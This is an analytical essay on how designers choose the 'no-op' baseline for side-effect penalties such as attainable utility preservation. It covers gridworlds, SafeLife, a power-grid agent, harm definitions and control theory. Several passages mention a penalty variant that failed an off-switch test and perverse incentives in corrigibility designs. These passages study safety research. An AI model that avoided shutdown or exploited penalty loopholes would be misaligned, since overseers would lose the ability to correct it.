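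More auxiliary functions had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most goals, so one random goal is often enough to detect it. That would explain why a single function works, but the worse results with more functions remain unexplained.

Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Doing nothing always has zero penalty, so an agent will stay where it is if the reward it can get by acting doesn't outweigh the penalty. A designer therefore can't judge the penalty by its side-effect score alone, since an agent that never moves can score very well.

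The SafeLife agents relied on the same one-step comparison that failed in Correction, without a model or rollouts. SafeLife has no off-switch that would have exposed the problem. A 2021 note in *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes another limit. When a robot damages nearby objects, its auxiliary values change because the damage affects what it can do later, but damage on the other side of the world may not change them.

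### Later uses

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a reward for helping others. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent can move in four directions, smash adjacent vats or take a no-op. It earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and smashing a vat can shorten its path.

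The side-effect penalty is AUP's average over random goals, except that only decreases count. A second term applies the same values to the other person's situation. It rewards the agent when an action leaves that person better off than a no-op would have done, and charges it when the person ends up worse off. Tong and colleagues trained agents with and without each term:

| Rewards in training | Vats left whole, with nobody inside | People rescued, when rescue takes a detour |
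|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 0% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0% |
| Task and empathy term | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

With the side-effect penalty alone, the agent protects the vats but leaves the person trapped, because the no-op is the zero point and failing to rescue someone incurs no penalty. The empathy term changes the outcome for the trapped person, and adding the side-effect penalty to it changed the results very little in the levels with someone to rescue. Tong and colleagues count only decreases, which does no harm in these levels but brings back the version of AUP that failed the off-switch test.

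In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses AUP as one of five objectives for an assistant that should let people shut it down. In the one-round version of the problem, the assistant can act immediately and bypass the off-switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. None of these is a no-op, so Nayebi adds a symbolic action that leaves the state unchanged. The assistant can't choose this action, which serves only as the zero point for the penalty. The penalty is the average change in the assistant's auxiliary values, as far as it can estimate them, compared with leaving the state unchanged.

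In Nayebi's multi-round version, the designer may include a real no-op in the action set. The model tracks how far people have lost control of the assistant, and an action is acceptable only if it doesn't raise the expected loss above its level after a no-op. But the designer sets how much each action, including the no-op, adds to this measure. If the no-op adds 0.1, every other action is allowed to add 0.1 too.

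### What the zero point assumes

Turner and colleagues defend the stepwise baseline because it assumes that people keep adjusting to what the agent does. Like the assumptions behind the other two baselines, this one may or may not hold in a given environment. It is reasonable in a workshop where people rearrange their tools after every job, but in a locked archive that the curators have finished arranging, the starting state may be a better guide to what they want.

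Facts about the people around the agent can give a designer reason to prefer one baseline, but they don't determine which action should represent inaction.

The mathematics of AUP doesn't determine which action should be ∅ either. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty and the resulting Q-values converge, but the proof requires only that ∅ is one of the actions and that the scale is positive, so it would also hold if the designer chose "push" as ∅. In the example with the crate, pushing would then have no penalty, the scale would be 4 + 6 = 10, and staying put would have a penalty of 6/10.

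Turner and colleagues reject empowerment, another measure of an agent's influence, partly because it is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions. AUP avoids some of this sensitivity, since listing the same action twice doesn't change any Q-value, but it still depends on which action the designer labels ∅.

The agent can learn what follows from a no-op, so each Q_i(s, ∅) is a fact about the environment and the auxiliary goal. Treating these values as zero impact is a modelling assumption, and others are possible. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 blog post by Kosoy about agents that can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always defers, so the comparison is with the human's choices instead of the agent's inaction.

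## The view that the no-op is a designer's choice

On a third view, "no-op" is a role, and an action becomes the no-op when a designer assigns it that role. The convergence proof for AUP fits this view, because it holds whichever action the designer chooses as ∅.

### Environments without a no-op

Some designers leave the no-op out. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether AI models can find their way to a target viewpoint in a simulated indoor scene. The agent has nine actions: four steps of 25 centimetres, two turns of 45 degrees, two tilts of the head, and Stop. Stop ends the episode, so the agent can't use it to wait. It can stay in place by walking into an obstacle, since the simulator rejects moves that would cause a collision, but a rejected move still counts toward its step limit. A separate "wait" action would be of little use, because the target doesn't move and waiting would use up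 a step.

Adding a no-op can also change the task. A player may pass in Go but must move in chess, even when every move makes the position worse. Many chess endgames are winnable only because of this rule, so adding a pass would make chess a different game.

This is a problem for side-effect penalties that need a no-op as their reference. In *Standing Still Is Not an Option*, Eresheim, Kovac and Adrowitzer (2023) object that current versions of AUP assume that a no-op exists, which limits them to tasks where doing nothing for one step is a valuable option. An environment might have no such action, or its no-op might be useless or dangerous, as it would be for a robot in the middle of a jump. They introduce four baselines that don't need a no-op and test them on several AI safety gridworlds. They report that with these baselines AUP works for a broader range of tasks, with "only little performance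 losses".

The penalty therefore needs a reference value for each auxiliary goal, and a no-op is only one way to get it. The robot next to the crate can illustrate what a replacement involves. Suppose it has no ∅ and can only push the crate or step to the right. A designer might use the average value of the two moves as the reference, or the value of the better move for each goal:

| Reference | Reference values for the two goals | Penalty for pushing | Penalty for stepping right |
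|---|---|---|---|
| No-op, if there is one | 10 and 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the two moves | 7 and 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Better move for each goal | 10 and 6 | 6 | 1 |

The average doesn't work as a reference here, because two numbers are always equally far from their average, so the robot would have no reason to prefer stepping right. Using the better move as the reference gives the same penalties as the no-op in this example. But no action can do better than that reference, so the penalty would count only losses, like the version of AUP that failed the off-switch test.

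### Adding a no-op to the list

Even when a no-op is easy to add, a designer has to decide whether the agent should have one. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for generating skills for AI agents. Besides actions that change a skill's content, the method has an optional NOOP that leaves the content unchanged and has its own reward rule.

The experiments compare two reward schemes, "rollback reward" and "direct reward", each with and without NOOP. The effect of adding NOOP depended on which scheme the designer chose. It improved performance under rollback reward but lowered all three test results under direct reward, which fits other signs that direct reward made the model conservative. Without NOOP, rollback reward still beat direct reward by 4.42, 3.00 and 5.00 percentage points on the three tests.

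### "Do nothing" in a power grid

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, train an agent to stop cascading failures, in which the loss of one transmission line overloads others, by disconnecting working lines. Failures come in rounds, typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, and the agent can disconnect one line after each round. Action 0 is "do nothing", and every other action disconnects a particular line.

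The simulated grid keeps changing while the agent does nothing. If the grid has split into separate parts, generators in each part adjust their output, and customers lose power if the generators can't supply enough. Overloaded lines can also fail, with a 40% chance for a line carrying 20% more than its limit and certain failure for one carrying 50% more. All this counts as the environment's behaviour because Zhou and colleagues gave the agent control of line disconnections only. If the agent also controlled the generators, Zhou and colleagues would have to decide whether "do nothing" meant holding each generator's output constant or letting it adjust as before.

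The no-op has three uses in this model. It lets the agent be cautious when it isn't confident that disconnecting a line will help, and it avoids the cost of operations that would have little or no effect. It also replaces impossible commands. For example, if the agent tries to disconnect line 3 after it has failed, the simulator does nothing.

Zhou and colleagues found that the third use makes the agent spend training time on invalid commands and confuses those commands with legitimate decisions to do nothing. The reward function shows how this can happen. The agent loses 1 point if the cascade continues, 100 × (1 − e^(−0.01N)) points if N more lines fail, and further points if customers lose power. It also loses a small amount α if it tries to disconnect a line, even one that has already failed.

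Suppose α is 0.5, the cascade continues, two more lines fail, and no customers lose power. An agent that chose to do nothing gets about −2.98, while one that tried to disconnect line 3, which had already failed, gets −3.48, although the grid is in the same state. If the training data recorded only what the simulator did, it would contain two different rewards for "do nothing" in the same situation. If it recorded the agent's command, the agent would have to learn separately for each failed line that disconnecting it is pointless.

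Their solution is to mask impossible commands. The agent's neural network scores each action, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Before this step, the program replaces the score of every impossible command with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. The simulator then does nothing only when the agent chooses the no-op.

The charge α also affects when the agent prefers to do nothing. Zhou and colleagues compare two cascades. In the first, three lines fail at once and the failures then stop, for a penalty of about 4 points. In the second, the agent disconnects a line, one more fails, and another fails in the next round, for a penalty of about 5. The difference comes from α, which is close to 1 in this example. The designers therefore made inaction the better choice here by charging for action, though they had a practical reason, since switching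 lines usually has a cost in a real grid.

Zhou and colleagues also start training from a policy that favors "do nothing". They treat a grid without an agent as one whose agent always does nothing, and they want the trained agent to improve on that. They collect grid states by acting at random, label every state "do nothing", and train the network to reproduce the label while leaving the other actions some probability, so that it can still explore. On the larger of two test grids, training with this starting point and masking converged faster than standard PPO, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. After training, "do nothing" was still the agent's most frequent action.

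Replacing impossible commands with a default works only if the default is always possible. In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) avoid this issue when they test agents on problems written in RDDL, a language for describing decision problems. They exclude problems in which the state determines which actions the agent may take, and all the remaining problems let the agent do nothing.

### Idle policies as yardsticks

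Designers also judge policies by comparing them with one that always takes the no-op. *Baselines*, a documentation page for a wildfire-fighting benchmark, recommends this comparison to check whether an agent's rewards come from its own actions or from outside factors, such as the natural course of the fires or other agents' work. For example, if 30 out of 100 fires would burn out on their own, a team that ends with 45 fires out deserves credit for only about 15.

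The benchmark has three other baseline policies. A random policy shows how hard the task is without any strategy. A policy that prioritizes the most intense fires tests whether it helps to concentrate on critical fires, while one that prioritizes the weakest shows how much reward an agent can collect by choosing easy targets. An idle policy is the best of the four for measuring what happens without intervention, but it can't be used for these other purposes.

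Nyberg and Johnson use random and do-nothing policies as a lower bound, to check whether their trained agents have learned anything useful. On two of their eight types of problem, the agents trained by reinforcement learning did no better than these policies. But a do-nothing policy isn't necessarily bad. Prost, a planning program that had the highest scores on most problems, barely beat the do-nothing policy on some versions of a problem called AcademicAdvising. Nyberg and Johnson couldn't tell whether Prost was unsuited to this problem or doing nothing was the best strategy, in which case the do-nothing score would be the upper bound. Their own trained agent averaged 0.77 on AcademicAdvising, compared with 0.41 for Prost, which suggests that some actions were useful.

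A researcher can even decide which actions were no-ops after the agent has taken them. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) labels an action in a recording of an agent as a no-op if it left the environment unchanged and the agent was either repeating itself or received feedback that the command had no effect. Opening a document for the first time might leave the environment unchanged, but it isn't a no-op by this definition because it gives the agent new information.

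If a no-op is any action that leaves the state unchanged, an agent in the corridor with the vase takes a no-op each time it walks into the wall from cell 1 while the belt is off. Staying in cell 3 while the belt is on is not a no-op, because the vase moves. This definition makes sense for finding wasted steps, but designers of side-effect penalties use the term in almost the opposite way, because a penalty needs an action that lets the belt run.

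### Default actions in the definition of harm

The same choice arises in defining harm. On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off had the action not been taken. To apply this, one has to say what would have happened instead. A formal version of the account from 2022 therefore makes the default action one of the inputs. If U measures how good an outcome is for the person, then in a case without uncertainty

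harm = max(0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome))

Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, which he would have liked. Let U be 1 if Bob has the clubs and 0 if he doesn't. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she doesn't give him the clubs. She has failed to benefit him, but the harm is 0. Now suppose Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The default is then that she hands them over, so the harm is 1.

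Alice has the same two options in both cases, with the same results for Bob. An observer who knew only how her actions affect who has the clubs couldn't identify the default, because it depends on what she owes him.

However, obligation doesn't always settle the default, because the right default can depend on the question being asked. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is what the doctor was supposed to do, the drug did no harm, because the doctor did exactly that. But people who ask whether the drug harmed the patient usually want to know what would have happened without it.

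A larger example shows how much the numbers can change. Half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. If these traits are independent, 80% of patients survive with either treatment. The table gives the number of patients out of 100 who die but would have survived under the default:

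| What patients receive | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 harms 10 patients, because half would have survived anyway and a fifth of those are allergic. Treatment 1 harms nobody by that standard, but it harms 16 patients if treatment 2 is the default. The zeros along the diagonal, like the no-op's zero penalty in AUP, arise because an action is being compared with itself. They don't show that the default is safe or morally right.

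Doing nothing is only one possible default here, and the definition of harm doesn't specify when to use it. Similarly, the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify whether a trial's control group should receive a placebo or an existing drug, so medical researchers have to choose.

### Why compare with inaction at all?

A sceptic can ask what distinguishes inaction in a formal decision problem, even while accepting that people give it a special place in their own decisions. The formal definition gives no action a special status, so any action could be the baseline for comparing the others. There are even more candidates if the baseline is a policy. The off-switch gridworld Correction has about 19 states and five actions, so always taking the no-op is one of 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion, ways to assign one action to each state.

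This objection concerns two ideas, inaction and a baseline. An engineer can measure which joystick signal is neutral with a voltmeter, but that is no reason to use that signal as the baseline for judging the others.

The sceptic is right that the formal problem leaves the choice open, but some choices can still be better than others. Many trains have a control that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Engineers chose braking so that the train would stop if the driver fainted. They could have made the train accelerate instead, but that would have been a mistake.

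Calling the no-op a designer's choice can therefore mean several things:

- A choice is arbitrary if another option would have done just as well. In the Atari game Phoenix, for example, it doesn't matter which of several equivalent joystick positions the minimal action set keeps.
- A choice is conventional if several options would have done equally well, but people benefit from all using the same one. Listing NOOP as action 0 is an example, and so is the name "noop", which some software uses to find an idle action.
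- A choice is purpose-relative if some options serve the designer's purpose better than others. The choice of a reference action for a side-effect penalty is of this kind.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine changing the choice:

| Choice | If one designer changes it | If everyone changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which equivalent joystick position to keep in Phoenix | No problem | No problem |
| Listing NOOP as action 0 | Software that relies on the old order fails | No problem |
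| Using "do nothing" instead of "push" as the reference next to a crate | The robot can push the crate without a penalty | The robot can push the crate without a penalty |

The choice of reference action is more than a convention. Designers could agree to use "push", but their agreement wouldn't stop the robot from pushing the crate into a corner. When an AUP agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop a pallet, Turner and colleagues concluded that "poor design choices create perverse incentives". They could call the choice poor because they knew what the penalty was supposed to prevent.

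A single definition can combine purpose and convention. Marklund and colleagues want to separate catastrophic outcomes from ones that are merely worse than they could be, and this purpose rules out two common reference values. They reject the best possible performance because an agent can fall short of it and still do good. They also reject the worst possible performance, which a knowledgeable and malicious agent would achieve, because they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product of pursuing other goals. They instead measure how far an agent's performance falls from the baseline value towards what they call orthogonal value, the value of events unrelated to what people want.

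Many sequences of states are unrelated to what people want, so Marklund and colleagues choose the probability distribution over sequences with the shortest description as a computer program. If several programs are equally short, they take the first in alphabetical order. They explain that the distribution needs to be very simple, but it need not be the simplest for the interpretation to hold. The purpose requires a sequence unrelated to human preferences, while the alphabetical rule only ensures that everyone who uses the definition means the same distribution.

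Designers usually can't work out from the decision problem what a side-effect penalty should protect, because they add the penalty in case the reward function R is wrong. They have to decide this separately, and they may disagree. In the corridor, one designer may want a robot that never interferes with the belt, and another may want one that keeps vases whole. Staying in cell 3 is a good reference for the first designer because it lets the belt run. The second might prefer to compare each action with standing on the pressure plate, or with a safe policy written by an expert. An experiment could show which reference is better at keeping vases whole, but the designers would still have to decide whether protecting vases should be the robot's job.

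## Whether the no-op can be found in the environment's dynamics

Suppose someone is given an environment's simulator with the action names replaced by letters. They can take any action in any state as often as they like, and so can learn the transition function T exactly. Could they work out which action is the no-op?

The three views first disagree on whether the no-op can be found in the environment's dynamics. If the no-op is the neutral input, it may not be identifiable from the simulator, because neutrality is a property of the interface between player and game. If it stands for the agent's absence, someone who knows how the environment behaves without the agent might recognise it. If it is a role that the designer assigns, there may be nothing in the dynamics to find. The answer depends mostly on whether the environment changes by itself.

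### When only the agent changes the state

In a static environment, the no-op is easy to find. Call an action an identity action if it leaves every state unchanged, so that T(s, a) leads back to s with certainty for every s. All identity actions have the same effect in every state, so an identity action is unique up to duplicates. The person can find it by trying every button in every state and discarding any that ever changes something. In the corridor with the belt off, only "stay" remains. Trying each move once in cell 3 rules out both, but trying "left" in cell 1 wouldn't rule it out, because it leaves the state unchanged there.

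Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, describe a small world where this works even without names for the states. The agent moves on a two-by-two grid whose edges wrap around, so "up" and "down" lead to the same cell, and so do "left" and "right". However many moves the agent strings together, there are only four possible effects: no change, a vertical move, a horizontal move, or both. With letters in place of names, the table gives the result of one effect followed by another:

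| | then P | then Q | then R | then S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | R | S | P | Q |
| Q | S | R | Q | P |
| R | P | Q | R | S |
| S | Q | P | S | R |

Only row R in the table repeats the header, so R must be "no change". The other three actions could swap letters without altering the pattern, so doing nothing is the only effect that someone who sees only the table could identify. But Dean and colleagues assume there is an identity action, and their algorithm for building such tables works only if the agent causes every change.

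Many environments have no identity action. In chess, for example, every move changes the board. On the wrap-around grid, an agent without a no-op could get the same effect by moving up twice, but that takes two steps instead of one.

Other actions do nothing only in some states. Dean and colleagues add a single wall to their grid and treat a blocked move as no change. "Right" then does nothing in one cell and "left" nothing in another, and the number of distinct effects rises from 4 to 26. In another of their worlds, "eat" consumes an item if the agent is in the same place as the item, and does nothing anywhere else. Once the agent has eaten the item, "eat" leaves every state the agent can still reach unchanged, so a person who started testing actions at that point would find two no-ops.

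### Learning duplicates from experience

*No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2023) presents a method that finds duplicate actions from experience. For each state, it estimates how much the next-state probabilities differ between any two actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The method groups actions that differ by less than a threshold, keeps an arbitrary member of each group, such as the first, and hides the rest from the agent. In a test where the action list contained up to 32 copies of "right", the learned divergence between the copies was zero.

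In one of their mazes, the agent has several equally spaced actuators, each of which pushes it in one direction, and an action switches each actuator on or off. With four actuators there are 16 actions, and four of them leave the agent where it is: all off, left and right together, up and down together, and all on. On the neutral-input view, "all off" is the no-op, but a search of this kind can't distinguish it from "all on" using the transition function unless the state also records something like the charge in a battery.

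The groups can also change from state to state. For MiniGrid, Zhong and colleagues list the actions as turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and "Noop", apparently their name for the action that MiniGrid calls "done". If the agent faces a wall with nothing in its hands, the last five have no effect. A program that keeps only the first of these would hide "Noop" and leave the agent to do nothing by walking into the wall. This is harmless in their setting, because the reward depends only on the state, but it would matter in a gridworld that penalizes the agent for hitting the edge.

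### When the belt is running

With the belt on, the person at the simulator sees the following from cell 3. Button B is the old "stay".

| State | Button A | Button B | Button C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (3, 2) | (2, broken) | (3, broken) | (4, broken) |

Every button changes every state in the table, so none is an identity action. B keeps the robot in cell 3, but the person can see this only because the designer wrote each state as a pair with the robot's cell first. If the simulator showed each state as a code number instead, B would change 17 to another number, just as A and C would.

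The one remaining clue is that, once the vase has broken, nothing else moves and B leaves the state unchanged in every cell. Someone who assumes that the buttons move the robot the same way before and after the break can conclude that B is "stay". This clue disappears if the belt delivers a new vase whenever one breaks.

The person could then ask the designer which part of the state belongs to the agent. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, use a model with such a split. The state is a pair (s, ξ), where s is the endogenous part, which the agent can control, and ξ is the exogenous part, which runs by itself:

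T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T_s(s′ | s, a) × T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

In the corridor, s is the robot's cell and ξ is the position of the vase. B is the only button that leaves s unchanged in every cell, so the proof for static environments applies again, this time to s alone.

The pressure plate breaks this split, because the vase's next position then depends on whether the robot is standing on the plate. The vase must therefore be in s, and B changes s whenever the vase moves. The same is true of any vase the robot can pick up or knock over. This is awkward for work on side effects, because the objects a penalty should protect are the ones the agent can affect, and none of those can be in ξ. The designer can still declare that only the robot's cell counts, but that choice can't be derived from the transition function.

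### Learning actions from video

Finding the no-op is harder when researchers try to learn actions from video, because they don't have the set of available actions. A latent action model uses two networks. The first compares two successive frames and compresses the change into a short code, the latent action. The second predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Ideally, one of the codes would come to mean that the agent did nothing.

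In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) ask whether the codes capture the agent's actions or irrelevant changes in the scene. Using a simplified linear model, they connect latent action learning to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. A background that changes a lot can therefore displace the action in the code.

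Lee and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model in which random background changes appear only in the second frame, so the predicting network can get information about them only through the code. If these changes are varied enough, no optimal solution has a code that is free of them. They also tested a trained model on pairs of videos showing different robots making the same motion. When the second frame came from the other video, the prediction resembled the wrong robot. It was 7.3 decibels worse than normal at matching the true next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse at matching the frame with the other robot. If a code depends this much on how the scene looks, an idle robot could easily get different codes in front of different backgrounds. The remedies that Lee and colleagues analyse, such as a small number of action labels or an image encoder that is less sensitive to the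 background, all use information from outside the prediction task.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a video of a television that sometimes changes channel. The television may be faulty, or somebody off camera may have a remote control. Schur proposes comparing viewers. If the channel changes equally often for everyone, the cause is probably the television. If it changes more often for some viewers, the difference must come from what they do, provided that viewers affect the television only through their actions.

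Suppose the channel changes in 5% of minutes for one viewer and 60% for another. The television might never switch by itself, and the viewers might press a perfect button 5% and 60% of the time. Or the television might switch by itself 5% of the time, while one viewer never presses the button and the other always presses one that works 60% of the time. Schur's theorem rules out this ambiguity by requiring the viewers to differ enough. When there are only two actions, the data must include one viewer who always presses and one who never does, but nobody has to identify which is which.

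Even then, the theorem recovers the actions only up to a permutation of their labels, so it doesn't establish which recovered action has which label. Schur needs a small amount of labelled data to assign the labels.

The numbering also has to stay the same from state to state. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives an example in which code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. The theorem that rules this out assumes, among other things, that each action's effect varies continuously with the state and that different actions always have different effects. The corridor violates the second assumption because "left" and "stay" have the same effect in cell 1.

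### A moving floor

Splitting the state doesn't always identify the no-op, because there may be more than one way to split it. Suppose the agent stands on a very long floor that moves one cell to the right per step. Under the neutral input, the floor carries the agent along. A step to the left cancels the floor's motion, so the agent keeps its place in the room, and a step to the right moves it two cells. Let x be the agent's position in the room and f the distance the floor has moved. The agent's position relative to the floor is y = x − f.

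| Action | Change in x (room) | Change in y (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral input | +1 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | −1 |
| Right | +2 | +1 |

The action that leaves the agent's position unchanged is "left" if position is measured from the room and the neutral input if it is measured from the floor. The pairs (x, f) and (y, f) describe the same states, and each fits Lee and colleagues' formula, with f as the exogenous part. If position is measured from a cart that moves two cells per step, "right" leaves it unchanged. The transitions are the same in all three descriptions, so they give no basis for choosing one.

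A wall could determine which action is the no-op. If the wall stands in the room, whether it blocks the agent depends on x alone in room coordinates, but on both y and f in floor coordinates. Only the room coordinates then satisfy the formula, so "left" is the no-op. If the wall is bolted to the floor and moves with it, only the floor coordinates satisfy the formula, and the no-op is the neutral input. A person who expects the no-op to be the same as switching the robot off, as Krakovna and colleagues assume, would choose the neutral input in both cases, since a robot without power moves with the floor.

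### Control models with given passive dynamics

Some control theory avoids the search by making the behaviour of the uncontrolled system part of the problem. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2013), in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*, use the equation

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω)

where u is the control signal, B(x) determines how strongly it acts, and σ dω is random noise. The passive dynamics a(x) describe how the state drifts when u is zero. Kinjo and colleagues estimated a and B together from data on a wheeled robot approaching a battery pack.

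A program can learn a(x) in this way because the designer has already chosen which control value is zero. On the moving floor, without noise, a is 1, B is 1, and u is −1, 0 or 1. If the designer instead numbers the same actions 0, 1 and 2, using v = u + 1, the passive drift becomes 0. The transitions are the same, but "left" is now the zero signal. Kinjo and colleagues' robot had a separate program that turned its head to keep the battery in view. The head could therefore move while both wheel commands were zero, and that movement is part of the model's passive dynamics.

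Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, extends passive dynamics to discrete problems. Instead of choosing from a list of actions, the agent directly chooses the probabilities u(x′|x) of the next state. Its cost at each step is

q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

where q is the cost of being in state x and p is the passive dynamics. Leaving the system alone means choosing u = p, which makes the second term zero. This form of the cost turns the search for the best behaviour into a linear problem, which is much easier to solve.

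Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails avoids that cost but incurs a control cost of ln 2, or about 0.69. The best choice lowers the chance of heads to 27%, for a total cost of about 0.38.

*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes the passive dynamics as those of the system "left to itself". *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) defines the problem by its states, state costs and passive dynamics. The designer supplies the passive dynamics, and they needn't resemble a no-op. In discrete problems, Todorov usually takes them to be a random walk. In the middle of the corridor, a robot left to itself might go left, stay or go right with probability 1/3 each. Staying with probability 1 would then have a control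 cost of ln 3, about 1.1, the same as moving left with probability 1.

A designer can't simply make "stay" the passive behaviour, because Todorov forbids the agent any transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics p. *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (2017) notes that a system that is deterministic when passive remains deterministic under control. If the robot always stood still when passive, it could never move. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) points out that uniform passive dynamics instead give a maximum-entropy problem, in which the agent is penalised for being predictable.

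Todorov also gives a method for computing passive dynamics p from an ordinary decision problem with a list of actions. It solves for p and q so that each action's KL divergence from p, plus q, equals that action's cost. The resulting p therefore depends on the costs as well as the transitions, and it can differ from the dynamics of the action labelled "do nothing".

This happens in Todorov's example, a machine whose condition runs from 1 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more damage. If the operator does nothing, there is a 90% chance that the number stays the same or rises by up to 8, and a 10% chance that it falls by 1 to 9. Each unit of repair shifts these probabilities by one place and costs 0.1. If doing nothing were the passive behaviour, each unit of repair would have a KL divergence of about 0.195, except near the ends of the scale. The actual cost is 0.1, so the p that fits the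 costs must differ from the dynamics of doing nothing. Raising the cost of repairs to 0.195 would make doing nothing fit, without changing how the machine behaves.

### Matching an action to known passive dynamics

If someone supplies the passive dynamics, a person with access to the simulator can search for an action that reproduces them. The proof for static environments also applies here, since two actions that both match the passive dynamics in every state also match each other. In a deterministic environment, Krakovna and colleagues' inaction function I(s) would be enough for this search. But there may be no matching action, as in Marklund and colleagues' gridworld, where the separate no-agent matrix describes progress that stops once somebody deploys the agent.

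More than one action can also match the robot's absence. If the robot was never installed, it has no position, so the person can compare only the rest of the world. In the corridor without the plate, the vase moves the same way whichever of the three buttons the person presses, so all three match. To prefer "stay" to "left", the person would have to care about where the robot ends up.

If a static environment has a no-op, the transition function thus determines it, up to duplicates. In an environment that changes by itself, the transition function still determines what each button does and which buttons are duplicates, but it may leave several candidates for the no-op. On the moving floor, the only missing information is which of three buttons is the no-op. The designer could supply it by naming one, but pressing buttons could not show that choice to be wrong.

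## How the choice of no-op baseline changes behaviour

On the moving floor, one designer might name "left" as the no-op and another the neutral input. Their side-effect penalties would then differ, and so might their agents' behaviour. This is the second question on which the three views differ. If the no-op stands for the agent's absence, replacing it with another action should stop the penalty from working properly. If it is a role that a designer assigns, some replacements should work equally well or better. The neutral-input view implies neither, because it concerns only what the controller sends.

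### How far a new reference can move a penalty

Naiff and Goel describe attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a form that makes this easy to work out. They treat the auxiliary values of each action as a vector, and the penalty as the distance between two vectors. Without the scale, the distance between actions x and y in state s is

D(x, y) = the sum over i of |Q_i(s, x) − Q_i(s, y)|

The usual penalty for action a is D(a, ∅). If the designer uses another action b as the reference, the penalty becomes D(a, b).

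For any three numbers, |x − z| ≤ |x − y| + |y − z|, because going from x to z by way of y can't be shorter than going directly. Applying this to each auxiliary goal and adding up gives two inequalities:

D(a, b) ≤ D(a, ∅) + D(∅, b)

D(a, ∅) ≤ D(a, b) + D(∅, b)

By the first, the new penalty is at most D(∅, b) higher than the old one. By the second, it is at most D(∅, b) lower. Together:

|D(a, b) − D(a, ∅)| ≤ D(∅, b)

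So changing the reference from ∅ to b can't change any action's penalty by more than the penalty distance between ∅ and b. The robot next to the crate had auxiliary values of (10, 6) for the no-op, (4, 6) for pushing and (10, 5) for stepping right. Its penalties under each possible reference are:

| Action | Reference: no-op | Reference: right | Reference: push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 1 | 6 |
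| Push | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 7 |

When "right" replaces the no-op as the reference, every penalty changes by exactly 1, the distance between the two actions. The no-op now has a penalty, but pushing the crate is still by far the worst option. The distance between the no-op and "push" is 6, which is large enough to reverse the ranking when "push" becomes the reference.

Changing the baseline can move two actions' penalties in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by up to twice the distance D(∅, b). The change cannot reverse a single-step preference between two actions if their penalized rewards differ by more than 2λD(∅, b), where λ is the penalty weight. Small changes can also add up over time. If the distance is at most 1 in every state and γ is 0.9, a policy's discounted total penalty can change by up to 10.

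In the gridworlds used to test AUP, a reversible step changes each auxiliary value by at most 1. Using such a step as the reference instead of the no-op would therefore change each penalty by at most 1 per goal, or 20 over a 20-step episode. In an open room, the choice of harmless reference action makes little difference. But the bound depends on the state, and in some states doing nothing differs about as much as possible from every sensible alternative.

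### When doing nothing means a crash

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the penalty covers only effects beyond those of the no-op, and the crash would spill the coffee anyway.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose one auxiliary goal needs a working car and a second needs a working car with clean seats.

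| Action | Auxiliary values | No-op as reference, losses only | No-op as reference, all changes | Steering as reference, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op (crash) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Steer | 10 and 6 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
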